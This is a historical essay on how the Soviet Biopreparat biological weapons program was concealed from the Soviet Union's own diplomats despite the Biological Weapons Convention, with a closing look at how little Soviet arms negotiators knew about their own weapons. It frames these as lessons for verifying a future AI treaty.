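# How the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program from its own diplomats, and what that means for an AI treaty

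## What was Biopreparat, and which treaty did it break?

Biopreparat was an officially civilian Soviet organization that ran research institutes and factories across the country from the mid-1970s. It made vaccines and antibiotics, but it also developed biological weapons, which use germs or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to sicken or kill people, livestock or crops. Biopreparat and three Soviet ministries ran the largest biological weapons program known to historians, and continued it for about twenty years after the Soviet Union signed a treaty renouncing such weapons.

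That treaty is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature on April 10, 1972 and took effect on March 26, 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 member states. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States became its depositaries, the governments that hold the membership papers. Soviet diplomats did much of the drafting. The British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament in November 1971 that the final text came directly from a Soviet draft of March 1971 (Hansard, 1971).

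### What the members promised

The convention has fifteen short articles, which the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons* reprints with a history of the talks. Under Article I, members promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins in kinds and amounts that have no "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such germs or toxins.

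Under the first part of Article I, the same culture of germs in the same building can be lawful or unlawful, depending on what the people in charge mean to do with it. The article doesn't list forbidden germs or set permitted amounts, because countries need live cultures to make vaccines and study disease.

Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the same activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control. Each government chooses its own measures. The article does not assign any office to check compliance, and it requires no reports. The United States did more than the text required. According to the U.S. Department of State, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the President in January 1976 that their organizations had been in full compliance on December 26, 1975, the treaty's nine-month deadline for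 destroying old stocks. Other governments had no obligation to do the same.

A member that suspects another of a violation can use Article V, which commits the two sides to consult and cooperate, directly or through the UN. In practice the question goes to a foreign ministry, and the answer can be no better than what that ministry knows and is willing to admit. Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has, and commits all members to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The Soviet Union, as a permanent member of the Council, could veto an investigation. Evidence was also scarce. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history of the program, quotes the book's description of American intelligence from the 1970s as "meager and often of dubious value".

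The Soviet Union could have lawfully left the treaty under Article XIII, which requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons, but it never gave notice.

### What the treaty left out

The BWC has no inspections. No foreign official had a right under it to enter a Soviet laboratory. France refused to sign, and its representative told the UN in November 1971, in a speech that CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* excerpts, that the convention would be a first step toward "disarmament without control". (France joined in 1984.)

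Britain first proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons and presented a draft in July 1969. The American and Soviet delegations worked out the later version between them, and Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that they deleted two key British provisions, on-site verification and a ban on research. He is right about the research ban. The British draft, which CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019) prints in full, would have forbidden research aimed at producing biological agents for hostile use, and the final treaty does not mention research.

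The on-site checks in the British draft were limited. A country that believed it had been attacked with biological weapons could ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, but a country that suspected secret production had to go to the Security Council, much as it does under the final text. The draft contained no routine visits. According to Hansard (1969), Fred Mulley, the minister who presented it, told the House of Commons that no inspection beforehand could guarantee that illicit manufacture was not taking place.

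So the Soviet program would probably have continued under the British text too. More of Biopreparat's laboratory work would have been plainly illegal, but nobody would have been responsible for checking it, and the Soviet Union could still have vetoed a complaint about production.

Members have since tried to fill the gap. In September 1986 they agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, about their biological work, and in 1994 they set up negotiations on a binding addition to the treaty. Those talks failed in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in the effort from outside government, still treat strengthening the treaty as work for the coming years.

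### The program

The Soviet military began working on biological weapons in about 1928. According to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the work had stalled by the late 1960s, and around 1971 the leadership approved a huge expansion based on new genetic engineering techniques. The military's records remain secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from scientists and managers who defected or later spoke about the program, and from Central Committee documents of 1986 to 1992 that researchers obtained in 2006.

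Leitenberg divides the expanded program into four parts. The Ministry of Defense had its own microbiological institutes and a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of crops and livestock. The Ministry of Health contributed facilities, including institutes that normally worked on plague control. The newest part was Biopreparat, which the state agency for the microbiological industry formally created in April 1974, but its main customer was the Defense Ministry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Building a Forward Line of Defense*. The program also had at least seven or eight standby factories that could start making weapons if the leadership expected a major war.

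Leitenberg estimates that the four parts together had 40 to 50 facilities, not counting the island. Other totals differ, partly because many sites also did real civilian work. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* refers to about fifty centers that gave "all or part" of their work to the program, so an institute that spent a tenth of its time on weapons counts the same as one that worked only on weapons.

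Staff estimates vary more, and they do not all count the same people. Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until 1992, gave two figures in his testimony to Congress after moving to the United States (Alibek (1998), in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). The next year, Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gave a breakdown by ministry and a total from Alibek. The Federation of American Scientists' page on Biopreparat collects other estimates.

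| Group | Estimated staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program, late 1980s and early 1990s | over 60,000 | Alibek |
| Whole program, scientists and technicians | about 70,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Biopreparat alone | about 32,000 | Alibek |
| Biopreparat alone | about 40,000, including 9,000 scientists and engineers | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Defense Ministry institutes | about 15,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
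| Defense Ministry laboratories | about 10,000 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Agriculture Ministry laboratories | about 10,000 | Arms Control Association |
| At least 47 laboratories and test sites | over 40,000, including 9,000 scientists | Federation of American Scientists |

These eight figures are not independent, since Alibek is the source for at least three of them. The pairing of 40,000 staff with 9,000 scientists also appears twice, once for Biopreparat and once for 47 sites, which looks like a single estimate described in two ways. The figures support little more precision than a range of 30,000 to 40,000 employees for Biopreparat and 60,000 to 70,000 for the whole program. Fewer people than that knew what the work was for, and one estimate reported by the Federation of American Scientists is that only 1,000 to 2,000 of the scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

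### Who was who in Moscow

The Communist Party and the Soviet government each had their own offices for defense and foreign affairs, and the party had final authority. Six bodies matter for what follows.

The Politburo, a committee of the most senior party leaders, was the highest authority in the country. Former Soviet planners quoted by Zilinskas say that under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, the Politburo took little interest in the technical side of weapons and left most technical decisions to the Defense Ministry. The staff of the Central Committee, the larger party body beneath the Politburo, prepared the papers for the Politburo's decisions. One of the staff's departments dealt with the arms industry.

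On the government side, the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw the development and purchase of weapons across all the ministries involved. Zilinskas thinks it played a crucial part in keeping the biological program alive. The Defense Ministry owned the program and was its customer. The ministry's General Staff, the military's central planning body, set up a Fifteenth Directorate in the early 1970s to direct the biological work.

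The KGB, the security and intelligence service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still building biological weapons and that they had to keep up. It also had its own small program that made poisons for assassinations.

The Foreign Ministry negotiated the BWC, spoke for the Soviet Union at its conferences and answered other governments' complaints. It had no laboratories and no authority over anyone who did. Zilinskas reproduces a chart of how the Soviet state decided which weapons to build. It includes the Politburo, the Central Committee, the VPK, the General Staff and even the Academy of Sciences, but not the Foreign Ministry. This was an ordinary division of labor for most weapons, but for a weapon banned by treaty, it meant that the ministry responsible for the promise had no formal role in decisions to break it.

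### Timeline, 1969 to 1992

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10, 1969 | Britain presents a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. |
| November 25, 1969 | President Nixon renounces biological warfare and ends the American weapons program. |
| March 30, 1971 | The Soviet Union drops its demand that one treaty cover chemical weapons too. |
| August 5, 1971 | The American and Soviet delegations present identical drafts. |
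| Around 1971 | The Soviet leadership approves the expansion of its own program. |
| April 10, 1972 | The Soviet Union signs the BWC. |
| April 1974 | Biopreparat comes into being. |
| March 26, 1975 | The BWC takes effect, and the Soviet program is now in breach of it. |
| 1979 | Anthrax escapes from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. |
| September 1986 | BWC members agree to exchange yearly declarations. |
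| November 1986 | The leadership's papers begin to discuss the program, under the name "Special Problems". |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defects to Britain. |
| Spring 1990 | The United States and Britain deliver a joint démarche, a formal diplomatic protest, in Moscow. |
| 1991 | British and American teams visit Biopreparat sites; the Soviet Union dissolves in December. |
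| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the program and orders it closed; in September Russia, Britain and the United States agree on further visits. |

Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the treaty entered into force. He told his debriefers that the program was ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Their error is perhaps unsurprising, since foreign governments could see so little of the program. But nobody officially told the Soviet Union's own diplomats about it either, even though they lived in the same city as the men who ran it and served the same leaders. The diplomats kept assuring other governments that their country was complying with the treaty.

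A treaty without inspectors depends heavily on such officials, because other governments question them and they are best placed to object at home when a ministry wants to do something the treaty forbids. Every government that signed an AI treaty would have officials like this too. The treaty would be worth less if they did not know what their state was doing, because they could not answer questions accurately or object to violations.

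## Who decided on the program, and how was it kept secret inside the Soviet state?

Nobody has published the Soviet leadership's order to expand its biological weapons program. The scientists and managers who later talked about the program never had clearance to read such decisions. They knew about them from what military colleagues let slip at work or off duty.

The date of the decision is uncertain. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, put it in 1971 or 1972 and attributed it to the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. Ten years later he put it between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg, his co-author on the standard history, puts it at the end of 1971. If Leitenberg is right, the leaders approved the expansion about four months after Soviet diplomats presented the final treaty draft and about four months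 before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The earliest orders for which Zilinskas can give a precise citation are from 1973, when the Defense Ministry and the Central Committee created the Fifteenth Directorate.

### Ovchinnikov's appeal for money

Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist who later wrote a memoir, told Zilinskas that the program produced so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. The generals had nuclear missiles and saw little use for biological weapons. Soviet biology was also far behind, because until 1964 the party had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned the teaching of Mendel's laws of inheritance.

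Yuri Ovchinnikov was a Moscow chemist who studied substances from living things and had also built a career in the Communist Party. In 1970, in his mid-thirties, he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences. Soon afterwards he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, and he also advised the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK). Western laboratories were then learning to cut and recombine DNA. Ovchinnikov heard about this work early through his contacts abroad, and he wanted to catch up.

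Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, said that Ovchinnikov sent a memorandum to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971. In it, Ovchinnikov supposedly argued that the new techniques could solve old problems with biological weapons and that the country's defense depended on it. He asked for a long commitment of state money, on the model of the Soviet atomic bomb project. Pasechnik never read the memorandum himself, but friends at the Academy told him what was in it.

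In a well-known remark, Ovchinnikov is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas doesn't vouch for the wording, and a 1984 Wall Street Journal article had a different version, about vaccines and a virus.

The evidence that Ovchinnikov had influence with Brezhnev is firmer. The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg met Ovchinnikov in Moscow in June 1985 and noted that Ovchinnikov claimed Brezhnev's personal backing for modernizing Soviet biology. In 2013 Vadim Ivanov, who by then ran Ovchinnikov's old institute, told a Russian interviewer that Ovchinnikov had won over the party's leaders and that three joint decrees followed, in 1973, 1981 and 1985. Neither account mentions an offensive program. Lederberg recorded the reasons as medicine and agriculture, and Ivanov spoke of "biosecurity".

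Ovchinnikov's influence is well attested, but the claim that he promoted biology to the Politburo as a weapon rests on the memories of former weapons scientists. Nearly all those whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed agreed that he did, which would make him the person who did most to start the largest biological weapons program in history. Several added that weapons didn't interest him personally and that he wanted power, and money for the laboratories he favored. The generals may not have got what he promised them. According to Leitenberg, the stockpiles in 1990 still consisted entirely of older strains developed without genetic engineering.

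### Smirnov, Brezhnev and the General Staff

Ovchinnikov also needed the General Staff, which had the main say over new weapons. His ally there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had run the Red Army's medical service during the Second World War and then served as Stalin's health minister. Smirnov directed the biological program from the 1950s until 1985, and Domaradskij called him "our apologist for biological warfare". According to Zilinskas, genetic engineering gave Smirnov the answer he needed for colleagues who thought the program was useless.

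Accounts of how Smirnov argued his case are mostly reconstruction. Zilinskas supposes he told the doubters that the United States had merely moved its weapons work from the army to universities and private companies. He also thinks Smirnov had "undoubtedly" seen two articles that seemed to show American interest in genetic weapons. Two retired Soviet generals published one of them in 1977, too late to influence the decision. The other, on weapons that would harm some ethnic groups more than others, appeared in a U.S. Army journal in November 1970, so Smirnov could have seen it in time.

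The evidence that Brezhnev left decisions about weapons to the Defense Ministry comes from interviews with former military planners, who were talking about weapons other than biological ones. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff strategist, recalled that Brezhnev trembled when an exercise required him to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Zilinskas notes that the word "biological" doesn't appear in either volume of the study that contains these interviews.

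Zilinskas infers that Brezhnev treated biological weapons the same way. He thinks Brezhnev let it be known that he favored the new biotechnology, officials took the hint, and the General Staff worked out the military side. A top secret edict followed in 1971, and another in 1974 extended the technology to medicine, farming and industry. This account is plausible, but Zilinskas is inconsistent about who made the final decision. In one passage he says the Politburo delegated it to the Defense Ministry, and in another he says the Politburo made it. Both could be true if the Politburo approved what the ministry had drafted. He also suggests that the VPK had no part in the first decision because its staff didn't understand modern biology. That is harder to believe, since Ovchinnikov was advising the VPK at the time.

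Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped after Nixon's announcement, although reporters watched the destruction of the American stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that the United States was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Moscow had already made its decision by then, so his complaint is evidence that Soviet officials were distrustful, but not that distrust led to the decision.

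Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence knew from raw reports that the American program was over, but that people further down did not. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped the generals get money for the weapons they wanted. Officials who disbelieved Nixon had a reason to keep up with the Americans. Those who believed him also had a reason to support a Soviet program, because it could now give the country a weapon that no rival possessed or expected. The open record doesn't show which group mattered more.

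### What the Foreign Ministry did

Diplomats play no part in Zilinskas's reconstruction. In *Biohazard*, Alibek writes that nearly every important government institution played a role in the program, but he doesn't list the Foreign Ministry. The ministry was handling the treaty, however, and the same leaders considered the treaty and the program within a year or two.

Arkady Shevchenko, who later defected to the United States, saw Soviet treaty policy firsthand as a personal adviser to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. In a memoir passage quoted in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996), he wrote that the military strongly opposed any agreement on chemical or biological weapons. But Gromyko had already signed a proposal to ban both, the United Nations' 1969 *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, and he thought Moscow had to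 respond, for propaganda purposes, to the British plan for a separate treaty on biological weapons.

According to Shevchenko, the generals replied that the Soviet Union should go ahead and sign, because "without international controls, who would know anyway?" They refused to give up their stockpiles and insisted on developing more weapons. The Politburo approved the treaty on those terms.

The Defense Ministry's real objection was to inspectors. Shevchenko asked its officials several times why they were so firm. According to *Breaking with Moscow*, the extract published in Time, they answered that inspection could expose both how far the weapons had been developed and the country's readiness to use them.

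This account comes from a defector's memoir, written for American readers during the Cold War, and no Soviet document confirms the conversation. But Shevchenko published the memoir in 1985, four years before Pasechnik defected, and his main claim turned out to be correct. He also had no obvious wish to discredit Gromyko, whom he still highly respected, according to Time.

Shevchenko wrote about stockpiles and a huge department in the Defense Ministry, but the passage contains nothing about Biopreparat or genetic engineering. It is evidence that Gromyko and at least one of his advisers knew the military meant to keep its weapons despite signing the treaty. Shevchenko doesn't say whether anyone told Gromyko about the program's great expansion.

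If he is right, nobody tricked the Foreign Ministry into supporting the treaty. Gromyko got a convention to show the world, and the generals could keep their weapons because there would be no inspections. Diplomats who joined the ministry later had to defend the convention without having heard that conversation.

### The American deception

American deception gave Moscow some reason to disbelieve Nixon. From 1965, the FBI and the U.S. Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons to mislead Soviet scientists. After November 1969, according to Leitenberg, they also used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological program. The FBI and the Army didn't tell the rest of the government, and the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971. The operation ended by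 the middle of that year. Garthoff asks in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

As a result, American diplomats were working toward a ban with the Soviet delegation in the spring of 1971 while another part of their government was falsely telling Moscow that the United States was still making biological weapons.

The false reports reached Moscow during most of the period in which Zilinskas places the Soviet decision. He and Leitenberg once suggested that the mistaken belief in an American program "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012).

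Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, in his view, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers of 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, and Soviet intelligence apparently never worked out where the supposed American program was. His interviews with former members of the Politburo's staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists from the Soviet program led him to the same conclusion.

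This evidence is not decisive. The papers begin about fifteen years after the decision, when the leaders were discussing how to get rid of their stockpiles and had no particular reason to revisit old intelligence. The scientists were never allowed to see how the leadership reached its decisions. Leitenberg has good grounds for saying that no evidence of an effect has turned up, but that is weaker than evidence that there was no effect.

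Still, he is probably right about the main decision. In Shevchenko's account, the generals want to keep their weapons whatever the Americans do, and American cheating plays no part in their reasoning. The Soviet Union was also interested in matching the United States before the false story of a continuing American program began. Garthoff, whom Zilinskas quotes, found an entry in a Central Committee index for a top secret decree of August 1967, which reviewed the American chemical and biological program and called for Soviet preparations in response. The American program was real at that time. The deception could have expanded the anthrax work, as the 2012 book suggests, without being the reason Moscow broke the treaty.

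### Why it was more secret than the bomb

The Soviet government classified its biological weapons program at a higher level of secrecy than even its nuclear weapons. Zilinskas says this was because the treaty was about to make the program illegal, while no treaty banned the country's other weapons of mass destruction.

The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons could deter an attack only because everyone knew they existed. The state kept their designs, numbers and targets secret, and a leak about one of these would have left the others secret. The biological weapons program's existence was itself secret, so one convincing witness could expose the whole violation. The secrecy also meant that the weapons couldn't deter any country that didn't know about them.

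Very few people were allowed to know about the program. Leitenberg guesses that perhaps a dozen generals and colonels on the General Staff were involved. Access required a special authorization, the F clearance, which Zilinskas compares to the American system of separate access lists for especially sensitive secrets. The Soviet state divided up all its military secrets in this way, and its arms negotiators often knew little about their own missiles. But the program's dozens of institutes and factories also needed tens of thousands of workers who didn't have the clearance, and they had to be given some explanation for their work.

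### The legends

The Soviet term for a prepared cover story was a legend, and a weapons institute had two of them.

The open legend, meant for neighbors, local officials and other outsiders, was that the institute did civilian research, for example on vaccines. Around 15 percent of the work really was civilian, to make the story believable. Some sites may have been only cover. According to a 1992 Russian newspaper report that Leitenberg summarizes, two Biopreparat enterprises in Vilnius had no connection with weapons.

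The open legend couldn't explain the secrecy, and people might reasonably wonder why a vaccine institute needed armed guards. Under the closed legend, anyone who had to know a little more was told that the institute was working on defenses against a biological attack, and that this was why nobody could talk about it. According to Zilinskas, a regional official who got curious about the local Biopreparat institute would hear the same thing.

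The closed legend was especially useful because the BWC allows defensive work. Someone who saw through the civilian cover story would find a second one, that the work was defensive, and could still believe the Soviet Union was complying with the treaty.

The cover story also had a real program behind it. The Health Ministry's network of anti-plague institutes had led a defensive program called Problem 5 since the 1960s. Biopreparat scientists who worked on Ferment, the offensive program against people, knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover. Scientists on Problem 5, except possibly some institute directors, didn't know about Ferment, yet they contributed to it. They had orders to report especially dangerous germs to Biopreparat and the Defense Ministry, and military analysts went through their research for anything useful.

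People with F clearance knew that both legends were cover stories and that the program's purpose was offensive. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance. If other institutes were similar, the great majority of the program's workforce was never officially told its purpose.

### Addresses, files and briefings

The state backed up the legends with routine precautions. Secret institutes and agencies used post-box numbers in place of names and addresses. The Fifteenth Directorate, for example, was Post Office Box A-1968. Many other Soviet defense organizations also used box numbers, so the number did not reveal what the directorate did.

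Each institute had two KGB departments, the First and the Second, which handled security, kept the documents and controlled all communications. This made it hard for a scientist to keep evidence of his own work. Zilinskas repeats a story from two former anti-plague scientists about a colleague in Rostov who was genetically engineering plague bacteria. They said KGB officers broke into his office safe and took all his handwritten notes.

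The separation between ministries also did much to keep the program secret. Scientists in one ministry rarely learned what another ministry's laboratories were doing, and money for the program passed through several ministries, including civilian ones. About 150 managers ran Biopreparat in 1991. According to a newspaper report that Leitenberg cites, they were officers on loan from the Defense Ministry's own biological facilities, so people from the military program ran the supposedly civilian organization that hid it.

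Officials kept the program vague even in documents for the country's top leaders. For example, a Central Committee paper referred to it as "Special Problems," a name that revealed very little. By 1990, only four leaders supposedly knew everything about the program.

The government also limited what its citizens could read about the treaty. Pravda, the party newspaper, reported in 1975 that the BWC had taken effect, but it didn't print Article I, which contains the ban, or Article II, which requires members to destroy existing stocks or convert them to peaceful use. A Soviet microbiologist who read the report would have known the treaty existed but not exactly what it prohibited. Biopreparat scientists say nobody at work told them about it either.

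Scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes did hear about the convention, but they were assured that the Americans were violating it. The KGB made the same claim in its threat briefings at Biopreparat but never presented evidence. According to Zilinskas, some of those who had to attend found the briefings crude, though he thinks military scientists and planners may have believed them. The briefings at least gave people who knew they were making weapons a reason to continue.

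### Did the legends fool anyone?

Domaradskij said that only someone as naive as a baby with milk still wet on his lips could have missed what the work was for. But Zilinskas concluded that most of the scientists, engineers and technicians didn't know the ultimate purpose of their work.

Neither view rests on very good evidence. Domaradskij knew the program well, but he was a senior figure in it, and what was obvious to him may not have been obvious to a laboratory assistant. Much of the evidence for the other view comes from former participants, who had a strong reason after 1992 to say that they hadn't known.

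How much a worker understood about the program must have depended on his job. A technician who looked after equipment or grew cultures might have seen only what he would have seen in a vaccine plant. A researcher ordered to make a disease harder to treat had much more to explain away. Even he could tell himself that a country has to study such a germ before it can defend against it, and the closed legend made that easier to believe.

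Domaradskij may well be right about the scientists, but the secrecy could still have worked. A researcher who guessed the truth had no document to prove it, and he might never have seen the text of the treaty. The KGB had an office in his building, and he couldn't safely ask his colleagues. He couldn't tell whether his institute was an exception or one of dozens. His suspicion was of little use to a foreign government, or to a Soviet official who might have wanted to object.

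The cover stories worked less well when a senior official asked directly. Shevchenko was a diplomat with no role in the program, and Defense Ministry officials told him that they had the weapons and didn't want inspectors to see them. But no one from inside the program defected until Pasechnik, who directed an institute.

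## What did Soviet arms negotiators know about their own country's weapons?

Soviet diplomats often knew very little about their country's legal weapons either. They spent much of the Cold War negotiating over missiles and bombers, but the military wouldn't tell them what it had.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, said that the Foreign Ministry "really knew very little" about what the military was thinking or which weapons it was preparing. He was speaking in May 1994 at a meeting of retired Soviet and American officials in the US state of Georgia. They had met to review the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the negotiations on long-range nuclear weapons that ran from 1969 to 1979. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) contains the transcript.

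### The bomber Dobrynin never saw

Dobrynin called the Soviet Tu-22M bomber by its Western name, Backfire, even in his telegrams to Moscow, because the names of Soviet aircraft and missiles were secret and the diplomats didn't know them. He never saw the plane, only one photograph of it in an American magazine. He once asked Gromyko, the foreign minister, whether diplomats negotiating about bombers could visit a factory or an airfield to see some. This was impossible because the bombers were top secret.

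Dobrynin would have understood what he saw there. He had trained at the Moscow Aviation Institute and had good connections at an aircraft design bureau.

Dobrynin also said that in the whole history of the talks, the Soviet side never volunteered a figure for its own nuclear weapons. According to him, it waited for the Americans to give one and then agreed with it or corrected it. This is an overstatement, because the Soviet Union listed its own launchers and bombers in a signed memorandum that came with the SALT II treaty of June 1979. But by then the talks had been going on for almost ten years.

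Soviet diplomats didn't know their country's military doctrine either. Dobrynin said that he and his friends had learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. His instructions might forbid compromise on some point but not explain why it mattered. On visits home, he picked up pieces of information from friends at the General Staff and the KGB, who would add, "Please don't tell anyone that I told you."

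This left diplomats in a weak position inside their own government. If a general said that one kind of missile should count as five of another, Dobrynin had no argument against it. Gromyko was in no better position. He usually spoke without notes, but he read from his papers on technical subjects.

The Foreign Ministry could also be unaware of military operations that were about to cause a diplomatic crisis. The Soviet armed forces approved their exercises a year at a time, in December. In the middle of one year, while officials were preparing for an important meeting with the Americans, Gromyko's deputy, Georgy Kornienko, learned by accident that a squadron of nuclear submarines would arrive in Cuba within two or three days. He found out just in time to cancel the visit. The Defense Ministry was sure that it had told Gromyko in December. Dobrynin thought that if so, Gromyko had forgotten.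 The Defense Ministry had apparently assumed that telling Gromyko was enough to inform the whole Foreign Ministry.

### Ogarkov's request

A well-known story from the start of SALT suggests that some Soviet officers wanted to keep things this way even in front of the Americans. Allison (1974) recounts it in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, published in the Washington Monthly. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the head of the Soviet delegation, became confused about whether the American Minuteman missile or the Soviet SS-9 was larger. The SS-9 was much larger. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on the delegation, broke Soviet protocol by correcting him.

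Afterwards Ogarkov urged a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues." One of those colleagues, Semenov, had been a deputy foreign minister for ten years.

Allison doesn't name the American or say how he knows Ogarkov's exact words, so the quotation is best treated as secondhand. Semenov's mistake isn't purely evidence of secrecy, because he could have learned the size of a Minuteman from an American newspaper and may just have had a poor grasp of missiles. If Ogarkov did make the request, it is stronger evidence of secrecy than the mistake, because he was asking a foreign government to help him keep Soviet secrets from Soviet officials.

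Dobrynin's account of the 1979 summit in Vienna makes the story easier to believe. Carter and Brezhnev wanted their defense ministers to meet. Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet minister, at first refused, saying that talking to Americans was a job for Gromyko and Dobrynin. When Brezhnev pressed him, he said he had no specific position to discuss. He agreed to go only after Gromyko offered him a fallback position that Soviet diplomats had been holding back in separate talks on troops in Europe. Even then, he refused to have Soviet or American diplomats in the room.

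### The Big Five and the Little Five

The Soviet leadership had a system for bringing diplomats and soldiers together. A Politburo commission known as the Big Five supervised arms negotiations. Savel'yev and Detinov, who both took part in the system and later wrote a book about it, date the commission to 1969, the year SALT began. The Little Five, often just called "the Five", was a working group below the commission, made up of officials from the same institutions.

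Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* lists the institutions: the party's Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defense Ministry, the VPK and the KGB. All but the Foreign Ministry also had a part in the biological weapons program.

The number five is closer to the number of institutions involved than to the number of people at the meetings. Vitaly Katayev, a missile engineer who joined the Central Committee's staff in 1974 and helped organize the Little Five, kept a large private archive that is now at the Hoover Institution in California. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) notes that 30 to 40 people attended the working group. Seven men prepared a May 1990 report to Gorbachev on the treaty then under negotiation. They included the foreign minister, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for defense.

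Yuri Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) talks from 1989. He couldn't make concessions on his own authority. The Five drafted his instructions, and ministers or the country's leader approved them. He writes that getting the five institutions to agree was as hard as negotiating with the Americans. A Big Five meeting on March 30, 1990, was mainly about how to count the nuclear warheads on bombers, but participants also argued over whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for defense, thought it did not. The meeting agreed on compromise instructions, and Baklanov then sent Gorbachev a separate opinion that the treaty would damage Soviet security. Nazarkin still thinks the system was necessary, because each institution was defending a real interest.

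Dobrynin told the 1994 conference that the commission "did a great service to us". He didn't explain why, but he had just been complaining that diplomats couldn't answer the generals' technical claims, and that a former defense minister, Andrei Grechko, had opposed any concessions. In the commission, the military at least had to defend its position to outsiders. Dobrynin joined these discussions after becoming a party secretary in 1986. He found them interesting, but the officers still gave the impression that they "had all the knowledge".

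So a seat on the commission gave the Foreign Ministry a say but no information of its own. CNA, an American research organization that studied Russian arms control policy in 2024, cites the two Fives as an example of a "fully engaged interagency process". Dobrynin's account fits both that description and CNA's warning that the military gains influence in such a process when it can monopolize the relevant information.

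Nazarkin had the same problem as late as October 1990. His instructions for a meeting in New York included the right to build new silos for the largest Soviet missiles, to replace those the treaty would eliminate. The military had added this without explaining it. When Richard Burt, his American counterpart, asked what it was for, Nazarkin said he could cable Moscow for an answer or offer his own explanation informally. He then suggested that new silos might be needed because of an accident such as an earthquake, or political developments inside the Soviet Union. Burt asked whether he meant Kazakhstan, where 104 of the missiles stood, and Nazarkin nodded.

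Soon afterwards the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, asked his Soviet counterpart, Dmitry Yazov, about the new silos. Yazov replied that none were planned. Cheney went home and told people that the Soviets had deceived Secretary of State James Baker, and the Soviet defense and foreign ministers had to send a joint letter to clear up the matter. Nazarkin had been guessing his own side's position in a nuclear treaty, though his guess turned out to be close to the official explanation.

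Soviet diplomats were probably better informed under Gorbachev than they had been in the 1970s. According to *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), he broke the military's "traditional monopoly on arms control experts" by giving civilian advisers a larger role. He also set up a new arms control section on the Central Committee's staff as a check on military advice, but put a senior military expert in charge of it.

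### When the ministry did get its way

The Foreign Ministry was not always so helpless. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, recalls in his memoirs that Libya offered $10 billion in the late 1970s for help with a nuclear program he regarded as military. Soviet negotiators agreed to a memorandum of intent without the approval of the ministry's leaders. Several days later the ministry received a paper for Gromyko to sign. The defense minister and the heads of the KGB, the VPK and the state planning agency had already signed it.

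Gromyko signed, but he added a short reservation about the spread of nuclear weapons. Kornienko then sent Timerbaev to the planning meetings with what Timerbaev took to be orders to cause as much delay as possible. The project failed, most likely because Libya ran out of money. But the Foreign Ministry used the episode to get the Politburo to create a commission on nuclear proliferation, which the ministry chaired. From January 1982, no Soviet organization could export nuclear materials or technology without the ministry's agreement.

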